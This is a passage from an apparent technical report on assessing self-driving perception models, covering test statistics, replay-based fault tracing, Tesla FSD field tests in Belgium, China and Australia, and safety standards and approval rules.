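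The benchmark's results suggest that the models do best in regions that are closer to their pre-training data. The benchmark can't establish this by itself because it doesn't compare models that differ only in their pre-training. The example company could still use the benchmark's design. If the company's model has a country input, the assessor can remove that input and test the model on similar-looking American and Japanese scenes whose correct labels differ.

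### What an assessor can test at each level of access

The tests available depend on how much of the system the company opens to the assessor.

| Access | Tests available | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and code | All of the tests above, including new control models and comparisons of features | Conditions missing from every dataset, and the contents of undocumented pre-training |
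| Outputs only | Paired edits, perturbations and slice searches; the three-model comparison if the company runs the other models | Whether the backbone or the later layers are at fault, and which training data caused it |
| Finished car only | Driving behaviour on a closed course or road | Whether perception, planning or a missing rule caused the behaviour, and errors that did not affect it |

With full access to the network, the assessor can study its internal responses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a planner built on a frozen pre-trained backbone. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal features as a small number of active components. They then edited images to change a traffic light or add a stop sign and recorded which components responded. Strengthening individual components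 changed the planned path or braking in predictable ways. This is better evidence that the planner uses those components than their response to the edited images alone.

They also varied the image, the intended route and the vehicle's past motion separately. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in these components, and its interactions with the other two inputs explained a further 18.5%. The planned path alone would not have shown an assessor how much of the planner's internal activity depended on the camera. A component may respond to yellow lines even if the model reads them correctly, so the assessor has to check the outputs to confirm any suspected fault.

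An assessor who can only submit images and read the outputs should ideally receive probabilities as well as final labels. If the probability of "lane line" fell from 95% to 55%, the label would stay the same, but the drop could indicate that the model still depends on colour. The company should freeze the model version before the test begins, and the assessor should supply the images. A written explanation from the model cannot replace access to its internals. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of four driving models' reasoning had little effect on the planned path compared with blanking the cameras, so a plausible explanation may have little to do with how the car drives.

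An assessor who has only the finished car generally can't run the base or control model, and each test takes far longer. On a closed course, the assessor can drive past a yellow line, cover it with white tape and repeat the drive. A consistent difference in the car's behaviour shows that it responds to the line's colour. But the planner may be correctly applying the Japanese rule for yellow lines, so the difference alone doesn't show a perception fault.

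A crash does not necessarily mean that a model failed to detect the other road user. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving via Distilled Planner* (2026) examines simulated collisions by a driving model called DiffusionDrive. In 95.9% of them, the model had detected the other road user before the collision. The paper counts a road user as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m, so some of these detections may have been intermittent. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the share was still 89.3%. Blaming perception for every collision would therefore usually have been wrong, at least for this model.

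Good driving can also hide a perception fault. For example, a car that mistakes the yellow line for the edge of the roadway can still stay in its lane. Road trials might eventually expose the mistake, such as when the car has to move around an obstacle, but the assessor could find it much sooner by checking the model's output.

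## How many test cases an assessor needs

A model's average miss rate can look good even if the model has a serious blind spot. Suppose 0.5% of the objects on Tokyo's streets belong to a slice in which the model misses 40% of them, and it misses 2% of all the others. The overall miss rate is

0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0219

or 2.19%. Without the blind spot it would be 2.00%, and few assessors would notice the difference.

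Averages can hide discrimination in the same way. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a train that may miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. A system that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million roughly meets that requirement on average, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. He concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately. An assessor therefore needs enough cases in every slice that matters.

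### Bounding a miss rate

If a model's true miss rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the assessor needs enough cases to make that chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For small limits, the number of cases n is roughly 3/p, where p is the limit. The 95% means that a model at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

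If the model misses k cases, the assessor has to add up the chances of seeing k misses or fewer:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Even one or two misses make a considerable difference:

| Misses | Upper bound after 299 cases | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Cases needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | 2,995 |
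| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | about 6,290 |

The assessor must choose the row before the test starts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an assessor plans 299 cases but will extend the test to 473 if there is one miss. A model with a true miss rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

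A test that allows no misses also fails many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) calculated that a system with a true miss rate of 0.05% needs 19,439 cases to have an 80% chance of establishing a limit of 0.1%. That is more than six times the minimum for that limit, but the larger test can allow 12 misses.

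An assessor can divide 20 by the limit to get the number of test cases, then pass any model that misses no more than 12. For a 1% limit, that means 2,000 cases. A model whose miss rate equals the limit would pass about 4% of the time, and one with half that miss rate would pass about 79% of the time.

### Twenty frames of one sign

Video frames are not independent cases. If a branch hides half of a stop sign, the model will probably misread the sign in most of the frames that show it. The within-sign correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are for frames of the same sign, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m frames of each sign, N frames carry about as much information as

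N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the test set has 250 signs with 20 frames each, and ρ is 0.8. The 5,000 frames are then worth 5,000/16.2 ≈ 309.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that frames are probably strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre, but only weakly correlated after 10 m. Ten metres may be enough for traffic in general, but it is too short for signs and markings, because a car can photograph the same faded sign from 50, 40 and 30 m away.

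When the model makes some errors, the assessor can measure the effect of clustering from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests of language models that works equally well here. If s is the score on one frame (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and s̄ the average over all N frames, the standard error of the average is

SE = (1/N) √( Σ over signs ( Σ over frames of that sign (s − s̄) )² )

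The calculation adds together errors on the same road sign before squaring them, which increases the standard error. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the ordinary calculation had overstated the amount of evidence about ninefold.

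The formula fails if the model makes no errors, because every term is then zero. In that case, the assessor should count each sign once. With 250 signs and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.2%, whereas treating all 5,000 frames as independent would give 0.06%.

Signs on the same street may also share lighting, traffic and a camera fault, so it is often safer to treat the whole street as the cluster. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results to see how much the average varies, and it draws whole clusters so that results from one street would stay together.

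### Rare objects and targeted sampling

Random driving is a slow way to test rare things. If an object appears in 1 of 10,000 independent scenes, a 95% chance of seeing it even once requires

ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956 scenes

The assessor would need about 3 million scenes to collect 299 examples. If an independent scene begins every 100 m, that is roughly 300,000 km of driving.

*Targeted sampling* means collecting more cases from a slice than its share of ordinary driving would supply. The assessor can use street-view pictures to find junctions with yellow lines, choose some at random and drive there. The random choice matters because picking junctions where the model has already failed would exaggerate the miss rate.

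The raw average of such a test no longer describes ordinary driving. Wiesbrock shows how large the distortion can be with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about 4 to 3, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results:

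overall miss rate = Σ (share of slice in real driving × miss rate in slice)

Suppose the assessor tests 300 objects from the blind spot in the opening example and 1,000 other objects, and the model misses 120 of the first group and 20 of the second. The raw miss rate is 10.8%. Weighting the two groups by 0.5% and 99.5% gives 2.19% again. The targeted cases hardly make the overall rate more precise, but they show that the miss rate in the blind spot is about 40%, give or take 6 points. A random sample of 1,300 objects would have contained only six or seven from the blind spot.

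Weighting can't make up for a slice with no test cases. The shares are also estimates, and they are hard to model because real roads vary in many ways at once. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that used this kind of correction to justify a specific reduction in real-world test driving. The company should therefore report each slice's own miss rate next to the weighted average.

### When some slices fail by chance

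If an assessor tests 200 slices at the 5% level and none has a real weakness, about 10 will look weak anyway. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the assessor tests each slice at the 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it can miss real weaknesses in small slices. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, which suits a search whose results people will check anyway.

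These corrections require the assessor to know how many slices there are, and an engineer who keeps thinking of new ones does not know that number. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses alpha-investing, which controls false discoveries without fixing the number or order of the tests in advance.

Splitting the data is easier to explain to an outsider. The assessor searches for weak slices on one set of streets, then tests only those slices on another. A second test at the 5% level would leave 0.5 of the 10 false alarms on average. *SubROC* (2025) combines such a split with a correction for the number of slices tested. It judges whether a slice is unusual by comparing it with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. With 1,000 subsets, the smallest p-value the comparison can reliably give is about 0.1%. That is low enough to meet a Bonferroni threshold for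 20 slices (0.25%) but not for 200 (0.025%), which is another reason to shorten the list first.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

In the earlier comparison of the base and fine-tuned models on 1,000 Tokyo cases, fine-tuning fixed 60 errors and introduced 15, so accuracy rose by 4.5 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate test sets gives a standard error of 1.08 points for the gain. Using the difference on each case, as Miller recommends, lowers it to 0.85 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 6.2 points. If several cases come from one street, the assessor can use these differences instead of the scores in the clustered formula.

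For a small slice, an exact test is better. McNemar's test uses only the cases that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, because the others don't help show which model is better. If fine-tuning made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. If five cases change, all for the worse, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%. With six, it is 3.1%. A slice with fewer than six changed cases cannot show a significant change at the 5% level, however worrying the individual failures are.

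A model may have forgotten some of what it learned even if the change in its overall score isn't significant. In the wet-line example, the one-point gain has a standard error of 1.1 points, but the 60 lines the new model no longer detects may share a cause worth finding.

Adding the control model creates three comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to test several models together, and its test is equivalent to the ordinary paired test when there are only two models. The assessor can then compare each pair using Holm's correction, which *evalci* also offers. The smallest of the three p-values must be below 5%/3, the next below 5%/2 and the last below 5%, and the procedure stops at the first that fails.

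### A test budget for Tokyo

The following budget sets the number of test cases at 20 divided by the limit, using illustrative limits. Each case is a different place, or a different road user on a separate occasion, and none of the streets appear in the training data.

| Slice | Highest acceptable error rate | Cases | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lines between lanes in the same direction | 5% | 400 | 12 |
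| Yellow centre lines | 5% | 400 | 12 |
| White centre lines | 2% | 1,000 | 12 |
| Triangular stop signs | 1% | 2,000 | 12 |
| Mopeds making two-step turns | 2% | 1,000 | 12 |
| Randomly chosen scenes, to estimate exposure and the average | – | 1,000 | – |
| Reserve for confirming newly found weak slices | – | 1,200 | – |

The assessor labels one image per case, taken at a distance fixed in advance, for a total of 7,000 images. Gottschalk and colleagues used German wages in 2019 to estimate that labelling costs €0.775 to €22.50 per image, depending on the detail required. At those rates, labelling would cost about €5,400 to €157,500, excluding the drives. If central Tokyo has fewer than 400 suitable yellow lines, the assessor can test all of them and use repeat visits to study the effects of weather and light.

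The company has to pass all five slice tests. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a model that is too weak in any one slice still has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test. But requiring five passes makes a good model more likely to fail. If the results are independent, a model with an error rate of half the limit in every slice would pass all five only about 31% of the time (0.79⁵), while one at a quarter of the limit would pass about 99% of the time. The company should therefore aim for error rates well below the limits, and budget for new streets in case it fails and has to repair the model.

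### Why a miss rate is not a crash rate

A car usually has several chances to detect an object. Suppose it takes five images while it can still stop, and the model misses the object in 10% of images at each distance. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misses the object in all five is 0.001%. If it misses the same objects every time, the probability is 10%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case and multiply the lowest single-image miss rate by the number of objects per kilometre. With at most one object per 100 km and a miss rate of 0.1%, their simple braking system would hit at most one object per 100,000 km.

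The timing of the misses also matters. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision despite a low detection rate if the gaps in detection were short. Long gaps affected safety much more than the overall detection rate did. *The missing link* (2021) describes a different kind of error, where repeatedly misjudging an oncoming vehicle's position can produce a wrong speed estimate and lead to a dangerous turn. The assessor should therefore keep the video of each approach as well as the labelled image.

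Whether an error causes harm depends on the traffic and on whether anyone can still prevent a crash. Suppose the example car passes one stop sign per kilometre and misreads 1% of them, or one every 100 km. If another road user is in its path on 5% of those occasions, and the planner or driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, the car crashes once every 20,000 km. A model that only just meets the 1% limit would then be far too dangerous without another safeguard, such as a map of stop signs. An assessor needs separate evidence for the 5% and 10% figures, which may change with the system because a driver who has learned to trust the car may react more slowly.

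## Tracing faults seen on the road to their cause

Much of the public evidence about driving systems abroad comes from people who could see only how the car behaved, such as road-safety groups, reporters and fined drivers. Suppose a car drives through a 30 km/h zone at 44 km/h. It may have missed the sign or used an out-of-date map. The software may lack a local rule, the planner may have chosen the speed badly, or someone may have set the car to exceed the limit. Only the missed sign is a perception fault, and it may not come from pre-training.

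### Replaying the drive

An engineer who has the recording and the output of each stage can usually separate these causes:

1. Save the camera footage, position, clock time, driver's inputs, settings, and software and map versions. Check that the driver was not pressing the accelerator.
2. Write down the correct output for each stage, including what the sign said, which limit applied and how fast the car should have gone.
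3. Run the recording through the same software and confirm that the fault recurs. If it doesn't, a delay on the road or random variation may be responsible.
4. Compare each stage's output with the correct one and find the earliest error.
5. Correct one output, leave the others alone and run the later stages again. If the fault disappears, it depended on that error.
6. Insert the same error into a recording of a similar street where the car behaved well. If the fault appears, the error is enough to cause it.

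Suppose the example car drives at 44 km/h on a Tokyo street with a limit of 30. The model reads the sign correctly, but the map gives a limit of 40, and the software uses the map. The driver has also allowed the car to exceed the limit by 10%.

| Correction | Limit the software applies | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 km/h | 44 km/h |
| Map only | 30 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Allowance only | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
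| Both | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |

Neither correction alone stops the speeding, so an engineer who expects a single cause could wrongly rule out both. The map causes most of the excess speed. Fine-tuning the model on more signs would not help, because it read this one correctly. The company should correct the map and find out why the software used the map's speed limit instead of the sign's.

A replay becomes less reliable once a correction changes how the car moves, because the recorded images no longer match the car's position. This matters little for the first moments after a change of speed limit, but the engineer needs a simulator to test a different lane change.

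The stages are harder to separate in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and change lanes while the driver supervises. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval, describes a neural network that learned to imitate human driving. Such a network may have no separate planning stage to correct, and the displayed speed limit may be only one influence on the car's speed. The engineer can still edit an input, for example by erasing a sign from the footage or changing the map, and check whether the planned speed changes.

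### Tesla in Brussels

The Belgian case comes from Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a test of FSD on low-speed streets. Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* gives start and end times 41 hours apart.

Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the group tested one new Model 3 with FSD version 14.2.2.6 in dry weather. The car drove 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit, some of them more than once, for a total of 59 passes. The group scored each stretch once and found that the car exceeded the limit on 16 of them, or 55%.

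The group's summary and many press reports give the car's average speed on those stretches as 44 km/h. According to Auto.cz, this figure is the average of the car's highest speeds on each of the 16 stretches where it broke the limit. In clearly marked zones with free-flowing traffic, the car exceeded the limit on 59% of stretches, with an average peak of nearly 46 km/h.

The screen showed a wrong limit on about 90% of the 29 stretches. In many cases, it briefly showed 30 as the sign the car had just read, then showed 50 as the limit in force. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* adds that the change came a few seconds later, without a new sign.

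Ninety percent of 29 is about 26, so the screen was wrong on roughly ten or more stretches where the car did not speed. Slow traffic or a narrow street may have held the car back. A test that recorded only speed would have missed the fault on those stretches.

Autoblog.nl reports that on the same stretches, a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign reader recognised every sign and always displayed 30, so the signs were legible. The C3 is not a control model in the sense used earlier, though, because its camera, software and training all differ from Tesla's.

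The driver's settings do not seem to explain the car's speed. Johanna.be had set Speed Offset to 0% and switched off Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts the maximum speed to the surroundings, including other traffic. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* explains that Speed Offset at the time let European drivers exceed the recognised limit by up to 50%. In a 30 zone, that allows 45 km/h, which is almost the speed the car reached, but an offset would not explain why the screen gave the limit itself as 50.

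A third setting, the driving mode, is in doubt. Electrek argues that Tesla designed the North American version to speed, and its writer's car reached 78 km/h on a 50 km/h road in "Standard" mode. Auto.cz reports that the Belgian car was also in Standard mode, but GoAuto (2026) lists Standard among the American modes unavailable in Europe. The European software may use the name for something different. Recording the settings screen before each drive would resolve this.

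### What could turn 30 into 50

FSD uses both cameras and map data to identify speed limits, according to GoAuto. The map data may have listed the limit as 50 and overridden the sign, or the software may have stopped applying the sign too early. A zone sign sets the limit on every street until the driver leaves the zone, so software that cancels it at the next junction would return to the usual urban limit of 50.

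Further drives could distinguish some of the explanations, even without access to Tesla's software:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The map gives 50 | The screen changes at the same spot on every pass, and shows 50 if the car starts inside the zone without passing a sign |
| The software cancels the sign too early | The screen changes at the next junction, or after a fixed time or distance |
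| The network copies human drivers who speed | The car exceeds 30 even while the screen gives 30 as the limit |

Johanna.be drove some stretches more than once, so its videos may already show whether the change happens at the same spot.

Because the car displayed the 30, this is weak evidence of an inherited perception fault. The sign reader may still have recognised the number but not the word "zone", in which case the software would treat the sign as an ordinary one and cancel the limit at the junction. Road footage from the United States probably contains few zone signs of this design. Tesla's engineers could check by giving the later stages the full label, "30 zone". If the limit then stayed at 30, the sign reader would be at fault. If it still changed to 50, they should examine the map and the rule for zones.

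The group found similar faults in residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h. The car exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 zones, with an average peak speed of about 26 km/h. The screen showed too high a limit in two-thirds of the 12 zones.

On Belgian cycle streets, the limit is 30 km/h and drivers may not overtake cyclists. The car's screen did not show the correct limit on any of the six streets the group tested, and the car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists. On one drive, it tried to pass the same cyclist four times, and the supervising driver stopped it each time, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*.

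The car had evidently detected the cyclist, since it was trying to overtake. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, quotes the group's view that FSD "neither recognizes nor appropriately responds to" the requirements of cycle streets. These are two different faults, which an engineer could tell apart by labelling the road as a cycle street in a replay. If the car stopped trying to overtake, the fault would be in recognising the street, but if it kept trying, the software would lack the rule or fail to apply it. In its own European tests, Tesla accepted safe overtaking as correct behaviour on roads with many cyclists, so the system may have learned a manoeuvre that is legal elsewhere but illegal on cycle streets.

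### Tesla's response and later changes

Neither Tesla nor RDW, the Dutch authority whose approval Belgium had recognised, responded to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD a learning system and said the driver remains fully responsible, which does not explain why the car displayed 50.

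Tesla had already acknowledged in *Article 39* that the system can get the limit wrong. It described a function called vision max speed, apparently the basis of Contextual Max Speed, as a correction for "incorrect speed limit determination". To show that this function does not cause excessive speeding, Tesla took 708 random samples from European drives in which the car was exceeding the limit its software had determined. After excluding the slowest traffic, Tesla compared the car's speed with the speeds of nearby vehicles in 680 samples. In 98% of these, the car was no faster than the median of those speeds.

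That result has little bearing on the Brussels fault. Every sample included at least one other vehicle travelling the same way, so the analysis left out empty streets. It also compared the car's speed with that of traffic rather than with the legal limit, and did not measure how often the software got the limit wrong.

A later European update capped Speed Offset at 10% and made it reset to zero each time the car starts. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that RDW also said other speed functions were now off by default. These changes would not correct the fault, because Johanna.be found it with both settings off. Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* gives the update's FSD version as 14.2.2.6, the same as in the July test. Tesla may have changed the map or other software, so someone would need to repeat the drives to see whether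 the fault remains.

### Tesla's own tests in Europe

Tesla reports much better results from fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. It says it did not train the system on these routes. The system passed over 99% of more than 230,000 tests, each an encounter with something such as a crossing or traffic light.

| Type of test | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
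| Pedestrian crossing | 47,313 | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 33,178 | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,516 | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Avoiding a bus lane | 1,234 | 1,329 | 92.9% |
| School zone | 649 | 652 | 99.5% |
| Living street (low speed, pedestrians first) | 196 | 199 | 98.5% |

The 98.5% pass rate for living streets seems to conflict with Johanna.be's finding that the car sped in 5 of 12 residential zones. The streets differ, and none of Tesla's six cities is in Belgium, but the scoring could explain much of the gap. Tesla counted a test as failed only if its safety driver took over. The driver was supposed to take over to prevent a traffic violation, but a car doing 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone would pass if the driver let it continue.

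The tests also cover fewer places than the total suggests. Tesla drove the six routes 611 times, but the routes together are only about 222 km long. Tesla calculated its confidence intervals as if every pass through the same junction were an independent case, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Repeated visits to the same places make failures easier to trace. Tesla's daytime results appear to be grouped by city. In one group, the car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, compared with 3 of 556 in the other groups combined. The same group has 97 tests of a highway entry, exactly a third as many, so the bus-lane tests were probably repeated visits to three places. A marking, a sign or a map entry at one of them may be the cause. Tesla's engineers could replay a few passes from each place before deciding to retrain the model.

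Tesla also recorded no collisions caused by FSD in about 994,000 miles (1.6 million km) of European testing. At the rates Tesla gives for manually driven Teslas in Europe, an ordinary driver would average about one collision, major or minor, over the same mix of roads, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. The European customer data cover far more driving, over 100 million km in five countries. According to Auto.cz, Tesla claims that its cars had 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD active than under manual control. Drivers choose when to use FSD and can intervene before a crash, so this figure reflects the car and driver together and does not measure how often the car misreads a sign.

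Independent evidence is harder to obtain. RDW, the approval authority, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. However, the European Transport Safety Council points out that the criteria and results are not public, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026).

Johanna.be, a critic of Tesla, found that the car generally behaved cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, which is consistent with Tesla's results at crossings. The system's ability to detect people seems to have transferred well to Europe. But Tesla had collected data from about 3.1 million km of manual driving there for training and validation, so good results in Europe do not show how the system would perform without local data.

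### The launch in China

Tesla released a limited version of FSD in China on 25 February 2025. According to Automotive World (2025), one blogger received seven fines in a single drive. The car had used bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and gone straight from turn-only lanes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had warned the month before that bus lanes with restricted hours would be a particular problem.

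Each violation has several possible causes, which an engineer could test by replaying the recording:

| Violation | Possible perception fault | Other possible causes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in a bicycle lane | The model classifies it as a car lane | The map lacks the lane's type, or the planner ignores it | Supply the correct type and plan the path again |
| Crossing a solid line | The model sees a broken line | The software applies a foreign rule | Compare the reported pattern with the paint |
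| Going straight from a turn lane | The model misses the arrows | The planner reacts too late to change lanes | Supply the arrows earlier |
| Using a bus lane during restricted hours | The model cannot read the hours | The rule or map entry is missing | Supply the hours, then replay with different clock times |

The solid line could be another marking whose meaning differs between countries. A single solid white line between lanes discourages lane changes in the United States but forbids them in China. If the model classified the line correctly and the car crossed it anyway, the planner may have applied the American rule.

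Restricted hours are easy to test because the engineer can change the clock without changing the scene. If the bus lane is closed to cars from 7:00 to 9:00, the planned path should differ between 8:55 and 9:05. If it doesn't, the engineer can enter the hours by hand. If the path then changes correctly, the system had failed to get the hours from the sign or the map. If the path still stays the same, the planner is not using the hours.

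### Thirty-four violations against fourteen

The state-owned news outlet Shine compared Tesla's system with two Chinese ones. Automotive World gives the results:

| Car | Traffic violations | Driver interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 34 | 24 |
| Li Auto L7 | 14 | 9 |
| Aito M9 | 14 | 12 |

If the cars covered the same distance and every violation was independent, a difference as large as 34 to 14 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But one mistake can lead to several violations. For example, a car might enter the wrong lane, cross a solid line to leave it and then turn illegally. If each mistake led to three violations on average, there would be about 11 mistakes against 5, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The count also leaves out violations that drivers prevented by taking over early.

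The test is reasonable evidence that Tesla's car performed badly in that session. It cannot show that American pre-training was responsible, because the cars also differed in their sensors, maps, planners and local data. The Chinese systems committed 14 violations each, so local development did not prevent such mistakes. An engineer would learn more from sorting the 34 recordings by the stage that failed than from the total.

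Musk attributed Tesla's difficulties to restrictions on transferring data and testing locally. A shortage of Chinese footage could leave gaps in the training of both perception and planning, but it is a less convincing explanation for faults that need little footage to fix. For example, engineers can enter bus-lane hours in a map, although someone still has to collect them and keep them up to date.

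Tesla apparently did much better in a later Chinese comparison. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving takes China's toughest test yet* reports that Tesla outperformed all its rivals without access to local driving data, and that Musk credited simulation and test tracks. If that is accurate, the data restrictions alone cannot explain the poor results at launch. But the article is weak evidence about the cause because it does not compare the old and new software on the same route. The test also included no bad weather or extreme road conditions.

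### A bridge in Australia

A fault that recurs at one place is much easier to investigate than a list of fines. In a 100-day trial in Australia described by the University of Queensland (2026), a Tesla using FSD began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached a particular small bridge. The writer suggests that road markings and layouts people interpret easily can confuse the system. The car also had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as in school zones.

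The weaving may be a perception fault. An engineer could compare where the model places the lane lines with where they appear in the footage, frame by frame. If the model's lines jumped from side to side while the painted ones did not, perception would be the likely cause. If the model's lines were steady and the planned path swung between them, the engineer should look at the planner, or at the map if it gives the road the wrong shape there.

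An engineer could test whether perception caused the fault by replacing the jumping lines with correct ones in a simulator. If the car then drove straight, the engineer could check whether the fault was inherited by running the pre-trained model and a control model on the original footage.

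## What safety standards and approval authorities ask for

Before the example company can sell its system in Japan, it must show that its evidence is good enough. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and AMLAS describe how to gather and organise that evidence. All four are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

### Four standards and methods

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It applies when a working camera and network classify a yellow lane line as the edge of the roadway, while a broken camera falls under an older standard, ISO 26262. In ISO 21448's terms, the yellow line is a *triggering condition* and the network's weakness is a *functional insufficiency*. The company has to reduce the risk from the pairs it knows about and search for others.

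ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a specification that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It defines a separate life cycle for each dataset, in which the company sets requirements for the data, collects and verifies them, analyses what could be wrong with them, and maintains them after release.

UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during service that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a maker of driver assistance would follow it by choice.

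In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the developers must not use the verification data to build the model.

Applied to the Tokyo model, they would require roughly the following:

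| Document | Data | Reused backbone | New country or retrained model | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Test scenarios that cover the ODD | Evidence about the behaviour of the whole function | A new search for triggering conditions | Implied, as a possible origin of a weakness |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A documented life cycle for each dataset | Evidence that it meets the AI safety requirements | An updated dataset and assurance argument | Implied, if the company counts them as training data |
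| UL 4600 | An argument that training and test data are acceptable | An argument for bought-in and older components | A check of every part of the safety case the change affects | Implied, through the rules on training data and components |
| AMLAS | Separate development, internal test and verification data | A justified choice of model | A return to the stages the change affects | Implied, as part of the development data |

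None of the four has a main section on pre-training data, which leaves a loophole. If the company describes the US footage as training data, it has to explain why the footage is suitable for a model that will drive in Tokyo. It could avoid this by describing the backbone as a purchased component, then document only the 20,000 Tokyo images and still appear to have covered its data. This is another reason for the assessor to insist on a training record that goes back to the earliest pre-training, whoever carried it out.

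### How an approval crosses borders

A 1958 United Nations agreement requires a country that applies a UN vehicle regulation to accept approvals that other members have issued under that regulation. The EU, the UK and Japan belong to the agreement, while the US and China do not. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

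Tesla's FSD (Supervised) does not meet all of the regulation's requirements. In its European submission, Tesla requested five exemptions from the 01 series of amendments. The first two would let the system start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads respectively. Under the other three, the system would still carry out a manoeuvre if the driver seemed inattentive, could corner harder than the regulation allows, and could sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

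The Dutch authority, RDW, therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* describes as an exemption for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as one that complies. RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026 and explained at the time that it was valid only in the Netherlands until the member states voted on extending it to the whole EU.

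Individual countries could also recognise the Dutch approval, and Lithuania was the first to do so. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) lists 12 countries that had allowed the system by late November: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. Only three of them, the Netherlands, Italy and Finland, are on Tesla's list of the European countries where it had tested most. So most of these governments accepted a system that had driven relatively little on their roads.

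### The vote that moved to December

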